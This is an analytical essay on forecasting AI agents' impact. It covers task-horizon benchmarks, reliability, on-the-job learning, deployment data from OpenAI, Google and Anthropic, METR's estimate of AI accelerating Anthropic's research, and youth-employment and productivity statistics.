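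None of the studies that Peng and colleagues reviewed makes the full comparison, but some come close. In a test called ChainSWE, coding agents fixed 58.9% of bugs when they started each fix from correct code, and 36.5% when they had to build on their own earlier changes. Of 663 failures on later bugs in a chain, 318 were on bugs that the same agents could fix from correct code. So almost half of these failures were probably due to the state the agents had left the code in.

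Failure on long tasks may not last, because firms can address it by testing more strictly and undoing bad changes early, without waiting for a model that makes no mistakes.

Problems with planning and memory are harder to assess. *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?* (Wang, Bai and colleagues, 2026) introduces HORIZON, a test that lengthens tasks step by step in four settings: websites, operating systems, databases and a simulated robot. Across more than 3,100 runs, success rates held up fairly well at first and then dropped sharply, at a different point in each setting. If every step had the same independent chance of error, the biggest drop would come at the first added step. The later drop therefore suggests that something besides such errors contributed to the failures, although the added steps may simply have been harder.

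An AI judge then sorted the failures into seven categories. Planning errors, forgotten instructions and limited memory made up a substantial share. In one example, an agent told to shop for new goods set the right filter but, after a lot of browsing, put a refurbished item in the cart, even though the instruction was still in its context window.

Wang and colleagues conclude that stronger models alone are unlikely to solve these problems, but their experiment can't show this because it covered only variants of GPT-5 and Claude 4 and didn't track the failures across several generations of models. People also checked the judge's labels on only 40 runs, and a label such as "planning error" describes a failure but doesn't establish why it happened. Forecasters should add years to a predicted date because of this study only if the models of late 2026 fail in the same ways.

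### Slow progress on reliability

Rabanser and colleagues compared models over time, testing 15 released between early 2024 and mid-2026 on τ-bench and on GAIA, a set of 165 questions that require web browsing and work with files. They ran each task five times, reworded the instructions, changed data formats and made tools fail at random. Their overall score combines an agent's consistency between runs, its robustness to these changes and how well its stated confidence matches its results.

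Over 24 months, this score improved moderately on τ-bench and barely on GAIA. The agents handled broken tools well, but many still did worse when the researchers reworded the request.

The result is less discouraging than it looks, because consistency scores can stay flat even when agents improve a lot. The measure takes the success rate *p* on each task and calculates (2p − 1)², so an agent that always fails scores 1, the same as an agent that always succeeds. If a better model raises the success rate on a hard task from zero to 50%, its consistency score on that task falls from 1 to zero.

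However, METR's results suggest that failure on long tasks may not last. Its first paper on time horizons, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), found that the 50% and 80% horizons grew at similar rates, doubling every 207 and 204 days respectively. If reliability had stalled while ability grew, the 80% horizon should have grown more slowly.

Rabanser and colleagues also found that, on GAIA, recent models hadn't become noticeably better at distinguishing their successes from their failures, and some of the newest were worse. This is a better reason for caution, because unless an agent can flag its doubtful cases, people still have to check all of its work, however high its average success rate.

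### Learning during a run

EdgeBench contains the best evidence on how fast agents learn from experience. Its 134 tasks include scientific analysis, software, mathematical proofs and professional work, and agents have at least 12 hours for each. They can test their work locally and submit it to a hidden judge for feedback.

An agent's score can rise over 12 hours because it is learning or because it gets lucky after enough attempts. To separate the two, the researchers tested Opus 4.8 on 17 tasks in two ways, with the same total time for each. It averaged 43.0 points in one continuous run, while the best of six separate two-hour attempts, with no memory of one another, averaged 36.1. The 6.9-point difference is what the agent gained from experience.

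Newer models learn faster. On 18 tasks where the models' first attempts scored about the same, the number of points a model gained in two hours grew about eightfold between GPT-5-Codex in September 2025 and GPT-5.5 in April 2026. Across the leading models, this gain doubled roughly every three months. Newer models also improved their best score with a larger share of their submissions, so the growth didn't come just from trying more often.

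Agents in EdgeBench got far more feedback than most employees do. In one run, an agent reconstructing the analysis behind the first detection of gravitational waves submitted 224 versions for scoring, and only 27 raised its best score by at least a tenth of a point. EdgeBench also measures learning only within a single run, so it can't show whether an agent would be better at its job the following month.

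### Is on-the-job learning a deep obstacle?

Patel (2025) thinks agents can't replace employees mainly because they don't retain what they learn on the job. He spent over a hundred hours trying to get language models to help with his podcast, on short jobs such as tidying transcripts and picking clips, and rated them five out of ten. His human editors also started with flaws, but they noticed small things, learned what his audience liked and became extremely good. A model could pick up his preferences during a session but lost them when it ended. He compares writing better instructions for a model to teaching the saxophone by sending each student away after one mistake and giving the next student a page of notes.

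The technical reason is that a model's weights, the numbers that store what it learned in training, don't change while people use it. Updating them is risky because new learning can overwrite old knowledge, a problem that Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* traces back more than 35 years. Notes and long context windows can partly substitute for updating the weights. Lee argues in *I don’t think we are close to “AI scientists”* that they don't capture the hunches people form from experience but can't put into words. He adds that the context windows of leading models had stayed at around a million tokens for about two years.

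Developers try to make up for this by training models on a very wide range of tasks in advance. Patel argued in 2026 that many important skills don't allow such practice. Nobody can replay a court case or the founding of a company a thousand times to see which decision made the difference, and the outcome may take years. To master such work, AI has to learn from a few real attempts, as people do.

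Patel also gives the best reply to his own argument. An employee may need six months to become productive, but a model that could hold those six months of experience in its context window might not need to change its weights. EdgeBench partly supports this reply, since its agents learned a good deal in 12 hours with fixed weights. The dispute is mainly about whether agents could do the same over months of work with little feedback, and no experiment described here tests that.

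Responding to Patel, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt argued that software agents today usually fail because they are confused or bad at acting as agents, not because they can't learn on the job. He also thinks the gap between AI and people is a matter of degree, and that AI is improving both at judging its own work and at learning from few examples. Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) examines the claim that AI would need millions of examples from every job and concludes that data shortages would slow progress but not stop it from accelerating.

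The two sides' dates are closer than their arguments suggest. In June 2025 Patel gave even odds that by 2032 AI would learn any white-collar job as easily as a person does. Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, gave even odds for the end of 2028. He expected AI to be speeding up AI research by then, so that problems that seem several years from a solution would be solved within months. The choice between these dates therefore depends mostly on how much a forecaster expects automated research to speed up progress.

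The obstacle also matters less for some forecasts than for others. Patel estimated that if AI progress had stopped in mid-2025, less than 25% of white-collar employment would have disappeared. Even a 10% loss would severely disrupt the economy, and it wouldn't require AI that learns on the job.

### Splitting long projects into short ones

Agents that can't manage a six-month project as a single task might still complete it if it can be divided into shorter ones. Cotra, writing in the newsletter Planned Obsolescence (2026), points out that people can't usefully divide an hour of debugging among several colleagues, because each step depends on the one before. But they routinely divide a month's work and nearly always divide work that takes years. If all large projects were collections of shorter ones, agents that could consistently do 80-hour tasks could handle a project of any size, with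 some agents managing the others.

Cotra's best evidence is that agents had already written a web browser and a compiler (a program that translates code for a computer to run). These projects would take a person weeks or months, far beyond the agents' measured horizons at the time. But they were also unusually well specified, and Cotra doubts that splitting projects into smaller tasks will fully work elsewhere. Dividing a six-month project so cleanly that nobody needs to understand the whole might itself take two months.

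Splitting a project doesn't by itself make success more likely. Suppose four fresh agents with 16-hour horizons each take a quarter of a 64-hour project. The chance that all four succeed is 0.5⁴, or 6%, the same as the constant-rate formula gives for one agent doing the whole project. If failure rates fall during a task, as in the Weibull curve above, a single agent would have a 20% chance, so splitting would reduce the chance of success. Splitting would help if failure rates rise during a task.

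Checking each piece before the next one starts produces the large gain. If a reliable check catches every failure and a new agent can retry the piece, for up to four attempts in total, the chance of finishing the project rises from 6% to 77%. This assumes the attempts are independent, which is too generous because agents fail some tasks every time. It also assumes a check exists. Software has tests that run in minutes, but a flawed market study may look fine until the product fails.

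Splitting a task into smaller pieces also does little for work that depends on knowledge nobody has written down. In *Where's my ten minute AGI?*, Ho (2025) examined why AI couldn't answer emails he had received. Each reply was a short task, and models write good emails, but they lacked the content of earlier conversations and a sense of what he wanted. Splitting the job would only mean passing that knowledge on more often. Failure on long software projects is therefore a poor reason to delay a forecast by much, while failure to manage a client relationship for several months would be a much better one.

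## Evidence from AI used at work

Records of real work include the incomplete requests, old systems and office habits that tests leave out. The most detailed records come from AI companies, whose researchers use agents throughout the day, but these records seem to conflict. At OpenAI, agents working alone fail at more than half of the tasks that would take a person a few hours. Yet individual engineers have used agents to rewrite programs hundreds of thousands of lines long.

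### Success by task length at OpenAI and Google

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) reports monthly success rates for the coding agents its researchers use. OpenAI used an AI classifier to find evidence of each task's outcome and grouped the tasks by how long it estimated a person would need. The rates exclude tasks with uncertain outcomes. Success rates generally rose from January to July, but the agents needed a lot of steering. In the four-to-eight-hour group, people intervened at least once in over half of the successful tasks.

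A sequel in November, also titled *Research acceleration* (2026), gives rates for tasks that agents completed on their own:

| Estimated human time | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

By October, agents completed the longer tasks more often than they had completed the shorter ones in March. The kind of work mattered at least as much as its length. Agents succeeded 79% of the time when researchers asked them to monitor a training run and 25% when asked to write code for the systems that run finished models. *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), from the Russian site iXBT, also reports success rates of 72% for answering technical questions and 29% for building the environments in which models train.

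In September OpenAI also announced that it had reached its goal of an automated "research intern", a system that can carry out well-defined tasks, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. A month later, agents still failed or needed help on 65% of tasks in the four-to-eight-hour group, so the announcement fits the success rates only if it means that the system completes such tasks some of the time.

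Google published a similar chart, covering a single period, when it released its Gemini 4 Argon model in October. The model's safety report, *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), finds no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI research, although agents are automating parts of it.

### Naam's 33-fold gap

In *The Real World vs the Graphs*, Naam argues that these records contradict the benchmark trend. Naam calculates that agents succeed 80% of the time on tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine minutes at Google. Naam adjusted the OpenAI figure upward to allow for ambiguous or impossible requests and for faults in the agents' tools.

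The benchmark figures in this comparison are estimates too. They are based on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which merges many benchmarks into one scale, and a rule of thumb that METR's 80% horizon doubles with every five points. The estimates are about nine hours for OpenAI, which is 33 times OpenAI's figure, and about six hours for Google, which is 41 times Google's. If the rule is now off by five points for the newest models, each estimate is off by a factor of two.

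More importantly, Naam claims that the gap is widening. From June to October, OpenAI's 80% horizon grew much more slowly than either the METR trend or the *AI 2027* scenario implied. Google's chart covers only one period, so it can't show whether the gap is widening.

If the gap between the benchmark horizon and the real one stays constant, it only delays a forecast. A 33-fold gap is about five doublings, so the delay would be about 18 months if horizons double every 3.6 months, or almost three years if they double every seven months. A growing gap is much worse for anyone relying on benchmarks. If the benchmark horizon doubled every 3.6 months and the real horizon every seven months, the gap would grow from 33-fold to about 310-fold in two years. Even so, agents would by then be handling real tasks 11 times as long as today's.

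### The gap widens mainly at high reliability

OpenAI's two published success rates allow a rough check, because they are enough to solve for the two unknowns in METR's curve, the 50% horizon and the steepness *b*. The next table uses task lengths of 2.8 and 5.7 hours for OpenAI's two groups, their midpoints on a logarithmic scale.

| | March | October | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steepness *b* | 1.0 | 0.66 | |
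| 50% horizon | 51 minutes | 2.2 hours | 5 months |
| 80% horizon | 13 minutes | 16 minutes | 19 months |

The 80% horizon is close to Naam's figure, partly by luck, since Naam's includes an adjustment and this one doesn't. It also grows very slowly, as Naam found. But the 50% horizon doubled in five months, close to METR's trend since 2023. The gap is also smaller at 50%. If METR's four-to-one ratio between the two horizons still holds, nine hours at 80% corresponds to about 35 hours at 50%, or 16 times OpenAI's 2.2 hours.

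The conclusion therefore depends largely on the success rate, and a forecaster should choose the rate that fits the question. Predicting when firms will leave agents unsupervised requires the 80% horizon or a stricter one. The 50% horizon is more useful for estimating how much work a supervised agent can take over.

The 80% row is also unreliable because it extrapolates from tasks on which agents fail more than half the time. If agents had completed 30% of the longer tasks in October instead of 35%, the same calculation would give an 80% horizon of 36 minutes. The result would look better despite the worse performance because the steeper curve implies higher success on short tasks. Success rates for tasks of ten or twenty minutes would give a much more reliable estimate.

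Requests that fail regardless of length can also lower the 80% horizon. Suppose an agent follows METR's curve with *b* equal to 1, but one request in ten is impossible to fulfil as written. The 80% horizon then halves, while the 50% horizon falls by only a fifth. If one request in five is impossible, the success rate stays below 80% even on the shortest tasks, however good the model is. Naam reports that adjusting for such cases doesn't change the overall conclusions.

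The next table gives the time needed to get from 16 minutes to two longer horizons, all at 80% success.

| Doubling time on real work | To 8 hours | To a working month (167 hours) |
|---|---|---|
| 3.6 months | 1.5 years | 2.8 years |
| 7 months | 2.9 years | 5.4 years |
| 19 months | 7.8 years | 14.7 years |

The range is so wide that one more year of OpenAI's data, with the same definitions throughout, would probably help a forecaster more than any new benchmark.

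### Why an agent looks weaker at work

Part of the gap comes from measuring people differently. METR times newcomers to a project, while OpenAI's estimates may assume a researcher who already knows it. If that accounts for the full tenfold difference, the remaining gap is 3.3-fold, or about six months of progress at the faster pace. Naam considers this difference in measurement too small to explain the whole gap.

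Unclear requests explain some of the rest. *FDE-GYM* (Yang, Yan and colleagues, 2026) tested their effect in simulated companies, using 95 tasks that experts adapted from real customer projects. In one scenario, a vice president at a drilling operator asks for a daily summary email and a chat box, and says the system that classifies downtime is out of scope. But the company is losing money because that system attributes the wrong delays to a contractor, who disputes the claims. An agent that builds exactly what the vice president asked for improves nothing that matters to the customer.

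The researchers gave agents the same problems with varying amounts of information. A score of 0 meant no improvement in the customer's own measure of success, and 1 meant as much improvement as an expert's solution. The three leading models scored 0.73 to 0.82 when the instructions stated all the relevant rules, and 0.39 to 0.62 when the agents had to discover them. Missing rules were a much bigger obstacle than mistaken requests, since replacing a clear statement of the problem with the customer's original, possibly mistaken request lowered scores by at most another 0.08.

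Some failures had causes other than poor communication. The best set-up, which used Claude Opus 5.5, obtained every key fact from the customer's staff on 23 tasks, but it achieved at least 80% of the expert's improvement on only ten of those. Employees also receive vague requests and have to find out what is wanted, so Naam's adjustment, which removes ambiguous requests from the count, is too favourable to AI for a forecast about unaided work.

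Researchers also change which tasks they delegate. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks that take researchers 2* (2026) notes that stronger models and better choices of tasks could both explain OpenAI's rising success rates. Suppose an agent's success rate stays at 79% on monitoring tasks and 25% on tasks that involve serving code. If monitoring grows from 20% to 60% of requests and the rest involve serving code, overall success rises from 36% to 57% without any improvement in the agent.

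Something like this may have happened. OpenAI's September figures show a marked increase in agents' use for monitoring and technical help, the two kinds of work with the highest known success rates. But researchers were also delegating longer and higher-level tasks, which would lower success rates. Without success rates for a fixed mix of tasks, we can't tell which effect was larger, so the five-month doubling time above might be too short or too long.

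Finally, the two measures define success differently. A program scores METR's tasks, while OpenAI uses an AI classifier to judge outcomes from whatever evidence is available. The AI judge for the Remote Labor Index passed two to three times as much work as human evaluators did. If OpenAI's classifier is similarly lenient, the true gap is larger than Naam's estimate.

### Heavy use despite frequent failure

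OpenAI's researchers use agents heavily even though the agents often fail. In October the median researcher used $2,400 worth of AI a day at list prices, up from $1,500 in September. Each day, agents ran for the equivalent of 5.7 eight-hour workdays per researcher, and more than two thirds of researchers had at least four agents running simultaneously at their daily peak. In a survey of 101 staff, the median respondent would have given up 40% of the team's headcount to keep the best coding agents for three months. Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026) reports that 27 of 28 researchers preferred the newest internal model to a mid-career engineer using a 2024 model.

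These are hypothetical choices by people who don't pay the bill, and OpenAI's real costs are lower than its list prices. Still, they are good evidence that agents don't need an 80% success rate to be useful to experts who can spot a bad result and try again. A long running time is much weaker evidence of usefulness, because an agent can run all night without producing anything.

The researchers also complained of agents' poor research judgment and of "AI slop". TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* adds that apparently finished work can need heavy correction. The researchers credited people with all the main ideas they named for GPT-6 Astra. But some who worked on GPT-6.2 Astra's initial training said they had developed ideas in conversation with Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, and one credited Codex with key insights. Another had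 "no confidence" that people would keep their advantage in ideas for long.

### Trials with software developers

Usage data can't show how long the same work would have taken without AI. Measuring that requires an experiment that randomly assigns tasks to be done with or without it. METR ran the best-known one in early 2025. Sixteen experienced developers listed 246 tasks from open-source projects they knew well, and each task was randomly assigned to allow or forbid AI. The developers took 19% longer when they could use AI, although they had expected it to cut their time by 24% and still believed afterwards that it had saved them 20%.

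The developers mostly used Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet, which are now many generations old, so this slowdown does not describe current AI, though people still cite it as if it did. The gap between the developers' beliefs and their measured speed is more relevant today. If experts can misjudge even whether AI speeds them up, other people's reports of a threefold or tenfold gain deserve little weight without supporting data.

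METR began a second round of the trial in August 2025, which its *February 2026 progress report* (2026) covers as part of its work on measuring how much AI speeds up AI research. Developers from the first trial now finished an estimated 18% faster with AI, with an interval from 38% faster to 9% slower. New recruits finished an estimated 4% faster, with an interval from 15% faster to 9% slower.

The new estimates are probably too low, because 30% to 50% of the developers said they had held back tasks they didn't want to do without AI. AI likely saves the most time on those tasks, so the trial left out some of AI's largest benefits. METR decided to redesign the experiment. As agents become more useful, fewer people are willing to work without them, which makes the cleanest deployment evidence harder to collect.

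METR also examined whether code that passes automatic tests is good enough to use. It asked maintainers, the people who decide which changes enter an open-source project, to review AI-written code that had passed the tests of a popular coding benchmark. They would have rejected roughly half of it, even after METR allowed for inconsistency in their decisions. The agents dated from mid-2024 to late 2025 and had no chance to revise their code after a review, as human developers routinely do. The result therefore doesn't establish a limit on what agents can do.

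Rejection by maintainers helps explain how a model can have a horizon of several hours at 80% success on a benchmark and a far shorter one at work. If an agent passes the tests on 80% of tasks but maintainers reject half of the code that passes, only about 40% of tasks end in acceptable code. If maintainers rejected half of even the shortest changes, the agent would not reach 80% at any task length. One round of review and correction might make many of the rejected changes acceptable, so this is another reason to record whether a success rate includes human help.

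### Rewriting large programs

Some of the strongest evidence that agents can already complete very long tasks comes from rewriting software in another programming language. In *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (2026), Jarred Sumner describes how Claude, supervised by one engineer, converted about 535,000 lines of the Bun project from Zig to Rust in 11 days. GitHub rebuilt the software behind its Copilot agent as more than 800,000 lines of Rust in three and a half months. Engineer's Codex reports in *The Codebase Rewrite is Back* (2026) that one engineer, with a team's support, did most of this work using about $120,000 of AI. The engineer estimated that a whole team would once have needed a year or two.

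Google is using Gemini 4 Argon for similar work. Business Today's *Gemini 4 Argon explained* reports that agents are helping to move code from C and C++ to Rust, including projects of more than 800,000 lines. StartupCafe's *Google anunță modelul de inteligență artificială Gemini 4 Argon* reports that the largest project is the core of Google's Fuchsia operating system, and that rewrites on this scale go through automatic and manual audits, tests in emulated systems and further verification before Google uses them.

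These projects are compatible with a 16-minute horizon at OpenAI. In a rewrite, the old program specifies almost exactly what the new one should do. Engineers can run both on the same inputs, find every difference and have the agent fix it. They can also divide the work into files or components. Few jobs outside software can be checked so completely, and writing a marketing plan or carrying out a merger is not among them.

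The projects are still evidence against forecasts that economic effects will come only once agents can work reliably alone. One engineer supervised work that used to occupy a team, which could change how a software company hires even if the agent never worked for a week without help. This evidence should change a forecaster's estimate for software maintenance a good deal, but the estimate for management consulting very little.

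### Is AI speeding up AI research at Anthropic?

If AI is already speeding up its own development, today's weaknesses may disappear sooner than past progress suggests. METR investigated whether this speed-up was happening inside Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the work took about two and a half full-time staff, who held some 15 interviews and examined data on benchmarks, computing power, headcount and AI use. METR took no payment, but Anthropic let METR use its models for the work free of charge.

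METR measured Anthropic's progress on well-defined tasks with AECI, the company's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Since October 2025, Anthropic's scores have risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR is confident that faster growth in the computing power used to train models isn't the cause. It guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration.

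If that guess is right, AI accounts for 80% of the 0.9 increase over the old pace, or 0.72. Without AI, the rate would have been about 1.18 instead of 1.9, so AI made progress roughly 1.6 times as fast as it would otherwise have been.

Other reasonable choices give smaller numbers. METR's alternative analyses range from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers gives 1.4. METR suggests this figure may be lower because Anthropic's earlier scores understated its models, or because Anthropic's models are less tuned to benchmarks than their rivals. With 1.4 and the same 80% share, AI's contribution falls to a factor of about 1.3. The OpenAI report also suggests a milder acceleration. According to iXBT, OpenAI's version of the index has risen 16.4 points a year since August 2025, about 1.2 times as fast as the 14 points a year that Epoch estimates since late 2024.

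The economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano dispute the cause of the acceleration. In Naam's account, faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of it, and their analysis leaves open how much came from AI. This doesn't directly contradict METR's finding about training compute, since a company can also increase its inputs by hiring more people, buying more data or running more experiments. Naam adds that Anthropic was partly catching up with competitors, which can be faster than extending a lead.

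METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders can't settle the matter. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* reports that Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, defended the redactions by saying the details could help others go faster. METR's conclusion deserves weight because its staff saw the data and hadn't expected to find much acceleration, according to Zvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. But it is still an expert judgment about one company, made without a comparison group.

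Anthropic's research could double in pace even if AI agents are unreliable on their own, because its researchers mostly use AI as an assistant. But this also limits the gain. If coding takes half of a researcher's time, making it instantaneous would at most double the overall speed of the work. Kwa raises a related problem with judging Anthropic's research speed by how much code it produces, since researchers can write and test many more ideas without finding good ones more often.

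The acceleration affects a forecast mainly through the growth rate, and it is easy to count twice. METR's recent doubling time of 3.6 months comes from models built with AI's help, so it already reflects whatever speed-up has occurred. Someone who starts from that figure and then doubles the pace again assumes a further acceleration. METR saw no sign of a major bottleneck over the next 12 months, but Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA y ahora sus modelos* (2026) reports that METR had changed its mind about bottlenecks several times and wasn't confident.

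### Biases to correct for

Deployment evidence comes from real work, but most of it wasn't designed for forecasting. Some of its biases make AI look weaker than it is, others make it look stronger, and a few can do either.

A careful study takes months, and models improve in the meantime, so its results make AI look weaker than it is by the time they are published. The newest models in METR's expenditure horizons, published in July 2026, were GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8. The Decoder points out that GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Fable 5 and Opus 5 came out before publication or soon after. Forecasters should date a study by the models it tested rather than by its publication. With a doubling time of 3.6 months, a study of year-old models is more than three doublings behind.

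Human help makes an agent look more independent than it is, and companies count that help differently. Anthropic reports that Claude led 26% of its AI research and development in August, up from under 1% in February. The Rundown AI explains that leading means doing most of a task from a broad prompt under a person's supervision, and that Claude supplied some of the ratings. Anthropic's figure can't be compared with OpenAI's 46%, which counts successes without human intervention on tasks of one length. Neither percentage measures the share of research jobs that AI could take over.

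Failures often go unreported. METR (2026), in its study of expenditure horizons, warns that accounts of AI's contributions to hard optimisation problems are difficult to generalise from because they favour successes. Companies also have little reason to write about big software rewrites they abandon, so a forecaster who sees three successful rewrites should want to know how many companies tried. OpenAI's mathematical results from October are a useful exception, because OpenAI keeps a public history of revisions. The day after releasing the results, it withdrew three manuscripts because of a sign error and revised 14 others.

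Staff surveys are weaker evidence than such records. In informal polls, Anthropic's employees estimated that its best internal model made them around 12 times as productive as they would be without AI, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development*. METR treated the polls as very weak evidence, partly because one person's gain doesn't carry over to the whole company. METR (2026) had already criticised a survey in Anthropic's February risk report for its small sample, coarse questions and framing.

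The choice of tasks can bias a result in either direction. An agent's success rate rises when employees delegate only what they expect it to do well. In METR's trial, some developers held back the tasks best suited to AI, which lowered the measured benefit.

Companies also have reasons both to overstate and to understate their progress. A developer about to sell shares or a new model gains from appearing to make fast progress, but admitting in a safety report that a model has crossed a danger threshold may oblige the company to add costly precautions. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but considers it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. METR also found that Anthropic's public report understated the acceleration under way. Google's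 finding of no significant end-to-end acceleration also comes from a safety report, so a forecaster shouldn't treat it as an admission against the company's interest.

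## Evidence from the whole economy and the delay before AI shows up in it

OpenAI and Anthropic use AI far more heavily than most employers, so their records can't show how much AI has changed the wider economy. Employment and output statistics cover ordinary firms. In late 2026, they show slower hiring of young office workers in some countries and very little sign of AI in total employment or productivity. How forecasters should interpret this depends on how large an effect the statistics could have detected and how long the effects of capable AI should take to appear.

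### Young workers in exposed jobs

The best-known employment figures come from *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026), which used records from the American payroll company ADP to follow between 3.5 and 5 million full-time employees from January 2021 to June 2026. The study divided occupations into five groups by *exposure*, an estimate of how far language models could take over a job's tasks. After ChatGPT's launch in November 2022, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell by about 11% in the two most exposed groups and grew by about 10% in the other three. Young people's employment in the exposed jobs was therefore 19% lower than if it had kept pace with the less exposed ones (0.89 ÷ 1.10 = 0.81), compared with a shortfall of 15% in July 2025. Experienced workers had no comparable gap.

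The 19% shortfall affects a small group of workers. Workers aged 22 to 25 held 7.4% of the jobs in a similar ADP sample, and about 57% of them were in the two most exposed groups of occupations, which makes 4.2% of all jobs. If this group had grown by 10% instead of shrinking by 11%, total employment would be about 0.9% higher. So even if AI caused the whole gap, it has reduced total employment by less than 1%. Employment in the main sample rose by 6% overall and by 4% in the most exposed group of occupations.

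AI probably didn't cause the whole gap. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that young people's employment grew 18 points less in the most exposed occupations than in the least exposed. After they allowed for education, interest rates and remote work, the difference shrank to 8 points, with a 95% interval from 19 points less to 3 points more. Exposed and less exposed jobs had also diverged at times before ChatGPT, and the gap is smaller in national surveys. Iscenko and Millet (2026) think the AI explanation is flawed. But allowing for education may hide part of AI's effect if AI is best at the kind of knowledge people learn at university.

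The results for older workers also have wide margins of error. Their standard errors are about three points, so the comparison could easily have missed a relative decline of 5%.

Economists at the Banque de France and the business school HEC Paris found a similar pattern in administrative hiring records from January 2019 to March 2026, according to ChannelNews' *28,3% de CDI en moins pour les jeunes entre 2022 et 2026*. But Statistics Canada found in its labour force surveys that youth hiring fell more in jobs with low exposure to AI, according to Head Topics' *StatCan study finds little evidence AI is driving youth hiring decline*.

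| Country | Measure | More exposed jobs | Less exposed jobs |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Employment at ages 22–25, November 2022 to June 2026 | −11% | +10% |
| France | Permanent hires at ages 21–29, November 2022 to March 2026 | −28% | −8% |
| Canada | Hiring rate at ages 15–29, six months before November 2022 and before August 2026 | −6% (3.2% to 3.0%) | −18% (4.0% to 3.3%) |

The French fall in hiring doesn't mean an equal fall in employment. Alliancy's *Les recrutements des jeunes décrochent dans les métiers exposés* (2026) reports that the number of permanent contracts ending among young people also fell, by 23% in the most exposed jobs and 6% in the least exposed. When fewer people leave, a firm has fewer posts to fill. The economists also looked at some 6,000 firms, almost 600 of which used AI intensively. Hiring of young people had followed a less favourable trend at these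 intensive users, but their total employment wasn't significantly lower. With so few of them in the sample, a modest fall could have gone unnoticed. The economists measured AI use only in early 2026, long after the hiring gap had opened, so they can't tell whether any given firm began using AI before its hiring slowed.

The Canadian result is better evidence against a large effect than against a small one, since surveys usually include few young people in any one occupation. The hiring rate in coding-intensive jobs fell from 2.5% to 1.9%, but it had been above 5% around 2020 and 2021, so the fall may be due to overhiring in those years rather than to AI. In France, permanent hires of developers and computer engineers under 30 fell by 42%, according to Journal du Net's *Les embauches en CDI des jeunes actifs reculent dans les métiers exposés*, and part of that could have the same cause.

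If AI were the main cause, hiring should have fallen most at the firms that use it. Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *AI Economic Indicators* (2026) describes studies that disagree on whether it did. Hosseini Maasoum and Lichtinger found that junior employment fell sharply at firms that adopted AI compared with firms that didn't. In Denmark, Humlum and Vestergaard found the same pattern by age as in the ADP data, but the pattern was unrelated to whether a firm encouraged its staff to use AI.

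Youth unemployment rose between April 2023 and late 2025. Economists at the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis attributed 2.9 points of the rise to a shortage of openings and 1.1 points to employers' shift towards AI-related roles and specialised skills, according to Entrepreneur's *Everyone Blames AI for the Gen Z Job Crisis*. Even the 1.1 points partly reflect demand for different skills rather than AI doing beginners' work.

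This evidence fits a modest effect of AI on entry-level office hiring better than no effect. The American gap kept widening long after interest rates had peaked, and it is largest in occupations where people use AI to automate tasks rather than to help with them. Interest rates or a general hiring slump can't easily explain either fact. But the effect is far too small and uncertain to count as economic change on the scale most forecasts describe.

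### Call centres and what companies report

Customer service should be among the first places where AI reduces employment, because the work consists largely of short conversations. Revelio Labs (2026), a workforce data firm, reports in *After a Decade of Growth, Global Call Center Employment Is Shrinking* that global call center employment is 5.3% below its December 2023 peak. The decline began in rich countries and coincided with the spread of AI chatbots. Jobs moving between countries can't explain it, because the count is global. But better self-service websites could explain some of it, and Revelio has no comparison group of similar jobs without AI. In the Philippines, contact centers and related business service firms added about 60,000 workers in 2025, according to their industry association.

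A fall of 5.3% in under three years is roughly 2% a year. The sample question is whether employment of American customer service representatives will fall by 30% in five years, which would require a fall of about 7% a year. American employment could fall faster than the global total, but someone who answers "yes" expects a clear acceleration and should be able to say what would cause it.

Companies' own accounts also suggest small job losses so far. De Lima, Johnston and Malin, of the data company S&P Global, found that the share of firms that had cut jobs because of AI in the past year was 5 percentage points higher than the share that had added them. For the year ahead, the share of large firms expecting to cut jobs was 13 points higher than the share expecting to add them, while among small firms the share expecting to add jobs was 3 points higher. These figures count firms rather than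 jobs, so a firm that cuts one job counts as much as a firm that cuts a thousand. Managers may also blame AI for cuts they would have made anyway.

Banque de France (2026) reports that manufacturing and service firms in the euro area tend to expect faster employment growth if they use AI more intensively. This doesn't show that AI creates jobs, since growing firms can better afford new technology.

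### Output and productivity

AI has already raised output, but mostly because companies are building it. The economist Jason Furman (2026) estimates in *The AI Boom's Two Engines* that data centre construction has raised US GDP by about 0.3%, or 0.6% with the accompanying stock market boom. Most of the construction money is spent on imports, which don't add to American output. Furman calls the signs of productivity gains from AI "debatable and not large". A forecast about AI doing people's work should leave out the construction, because it would have raised GDP even if the data centres had gone unused.

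Stanford's Transformation Tracker is designed to detect much larger changes. It follows 12 American indicators, such as productivity growth, interest rates, electricity generation and the share of income that goes to owners of capital, that should rise if AI were causing explosive growth. In May 2026, seven showed no evidence of transformation, three showed mild evidence and two showed strong evidence. By July, electricity generation was growing a little faster than usual, which left six indicators with no evidence of transformation (Stanford Digital Economy Lab, *Tracking the economic singularity*, 2026).

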